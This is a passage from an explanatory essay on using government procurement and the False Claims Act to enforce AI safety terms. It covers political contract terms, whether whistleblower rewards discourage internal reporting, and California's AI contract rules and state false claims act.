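Not every agency needs its own expertise, which would take years to build. A central office can write the term and an outside tester can report the result, so the contracting officer only has to check whether the new version blocked enough requests. The workshop article similarly recommends centralized purchasing and standardized AI contracts. Someone in the government, not a whistleblower, still has to decide which dangers are worth testing for.

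### Political terms

An administration can use its purchasing power to weaken safeguards as easily as to strengthen them. GSA's March draft, for example, banned refusals. Tillipman pointed out that vendors often block medical or legal questions because they expect the model to be confidently wrong. The draft therefore risked requiring truthful answers while forbidding some of the safeguards that kept them truthful, and it didn't specify who would bear the loss if an agency relied on a bad answer.

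The final clause is milder, but, as Will reports, it still lets the government request documents tied to the "unbiased AI principles." Under the FCA, a company that certifies its model as politically neutral could face triple damages if the government later disagrees.

States can also use procurement to counter federal decisions. Newsom's order requires California's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, state agencies will receive guidance on how to keep buying from that company. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* contrasts this with the Pentagon's use of procurement to punish Anthropic. A developer that sells to both the state and federal governments could face contradictory contract requirements.

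Precise drafting helps somewhat, since an official can stretch a word like "objectivity" much further than a count of blocked requests. But a contract can just as precisely require a developer to remove a filter. Only a statute can take that choice away from the agencies, and a later Congress could change the statute.

### Whether rewards discourage internal reporting

If the engineer could earn several hundred thousand dollars from a lawsuit, she might let the false invoices accumulate instead of asking her company to fix the filter. The law firm Akin Gump argues in *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs* that qui tam suits undermine compliance programs because employees can ignore internal reporting rules. The firm proposes a $15 million cap on awards, which it calculates would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases over 25 years.

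*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) provides some of the best evidence. Whistleblowers had reported internally first in only half of the FCA suits studied, and only 30 percent of the cases settled. These numbers appear to support the critics, but employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weak governance, and those companies were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Many of the employees who went straight to the government may therefore have had good reason to.

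Law firms that represent whistleblowers cite the same research as support for rewards. Whistleblower LLC says that the researchers examined about 5,000 suits from 1994 to 2012 and found no support for the claim that rewards increase meritless suits. Constantine Cannon's *Whistleblower Reward Programs Work, Harvard Business School Study Says* is more careful, noting that the study didn't attempt a full cost-benefit analysis.

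The share of all employees who report internally first is probably higher than one half, because the sample contains only people who sued. An employee whose company fixed the problem after an internal complaint would usually have no reason to sue and so wouldn't appear in the data. The study also can't show what the same employees would have done without a reward.

The concern about delay is serious for AI safety because a dangerous model may do harm while an employee builds a case. The law already gives companies a reason to welcome early internal reports, since prompt disclosure to the government can reduce triple damages to double. The monthly certificate would give them another, because the head of safety would need to hear about problems before signing it. Akin Gump's cap would not affect the invented case, where the largest possible reward was $900,000. A reward of that size may do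 little more than compensate the engineer for a damaged career. In a survey cited by the National Whistleblower Center, 69 percent of whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs or been forced to retire.

### States as buyers

California has had AI contract terms in force since February 2025, well before GSA. According to the California Department of General Services' *GenAI Procurement Policy & Procedures* (2025), the terms apply to purchases of any size, and contract managers are to monitor the AI for errors and bias. Contractors must immediately notify the state in writing if they intend to supply generative AI or to use it for work that materially affects the contract.

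If a risk assessment finds moderate or high risk, the contract must also include the California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025). These give the state access to security logs and require the contractor to track the accuracy, relevance and bias of the model's output. The contractor chooses the metrics, so a relator would find it hard to prove that they were poor, but a contractor that billed for a year without measuring anything would have little defense.

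None of these terms requires tests for dangerous capabilities. A department would need the state's approval to add the 1,000-request test by changing the standard terms, according to the State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language*.

California may adopt stronger terms. Newsom's March 2026 order gave two departments until July 28 to recommend certifications in which vendors would "attest to and explain" their safeguards. The harms it lists are illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations, but the list is open-ended and could include biological weapons. The state doesn't appear to have adopted any of these certifications yet. In September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI. On November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting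 even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards.

The federal government may resist. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) warns that opponents could challenge some of the March order's requirements as "onerous" under a federal executive order. A state has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, but that freedom has limits. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a state's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because the state was really punishing their conduct elsewhere. A term about the filter in a product that California buys is therefore less open to legal challenge than one about everything a developer does.

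California can enforce its terms through its own False Claims Act, which resembles the federal one but favors relators in several ways.

| | Federal act | California act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose money it protects | Federal | State and local, including school districts |
| Damages | Triple | Triple |
| Relator's usual share if the government takes over | 15 to 25 percent | 15 to 33 percent |
| Relator's share if the relator wins alone | 25 to 30 percent | 25 to 50 percent |
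| Minimum amount in dispute | None | $500 |
| Who can ask a court to dismiss the suit | The Justice Department | State or local officials |

Under the California act, a company can also be liable if it accidentally submits a false claim, benefits from it, discovers the mistake and doesn't disclose it within a reasonable time. If the invented developer had honestly misunderstood its duties, that period could start with the engineer's email to the compliance officer. The $500 minimum would probably rule out a suit over a 47-cent license.

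A California appeals court has applied the act to a safety term. In *San Francisco Unified School District ex rel. Contreras v. Laidlaw Transit* (2010), relators alleged that a school bus company had billed the district while breaking contract requirements on bus maintenance and pollution. The court let the case proceed and held that a vendor who submits a bill implies that it has complied with the contract's express requirements. That standard is easier for relators to meet than the one set six years later in *Escobar*, which California courts may choose to follow. The engineer's case would look stronger under *Laidlaw*, since her employer broke an express duty and then billed as usual.

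Section 4712 doesn't protect an employee whose company has only a state contract paid for with state money. The California act forbids retaliation against people who try to stop false claims, and it provides double back pay and, in some cases, punitive damages.

Elsewhere, an employee's options depend heavily on the state. Roughly 30 states have false claims acts, but some, including Texas's, cover only healthcare programs. Research by Heemin Lee of Baruch College, described in Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, suggests that state acts with qui tam provisions can help deter corporate fraud. If a state agency buys AI with a federal grant, a false invoice may violate the federal act even in a state without its own act.
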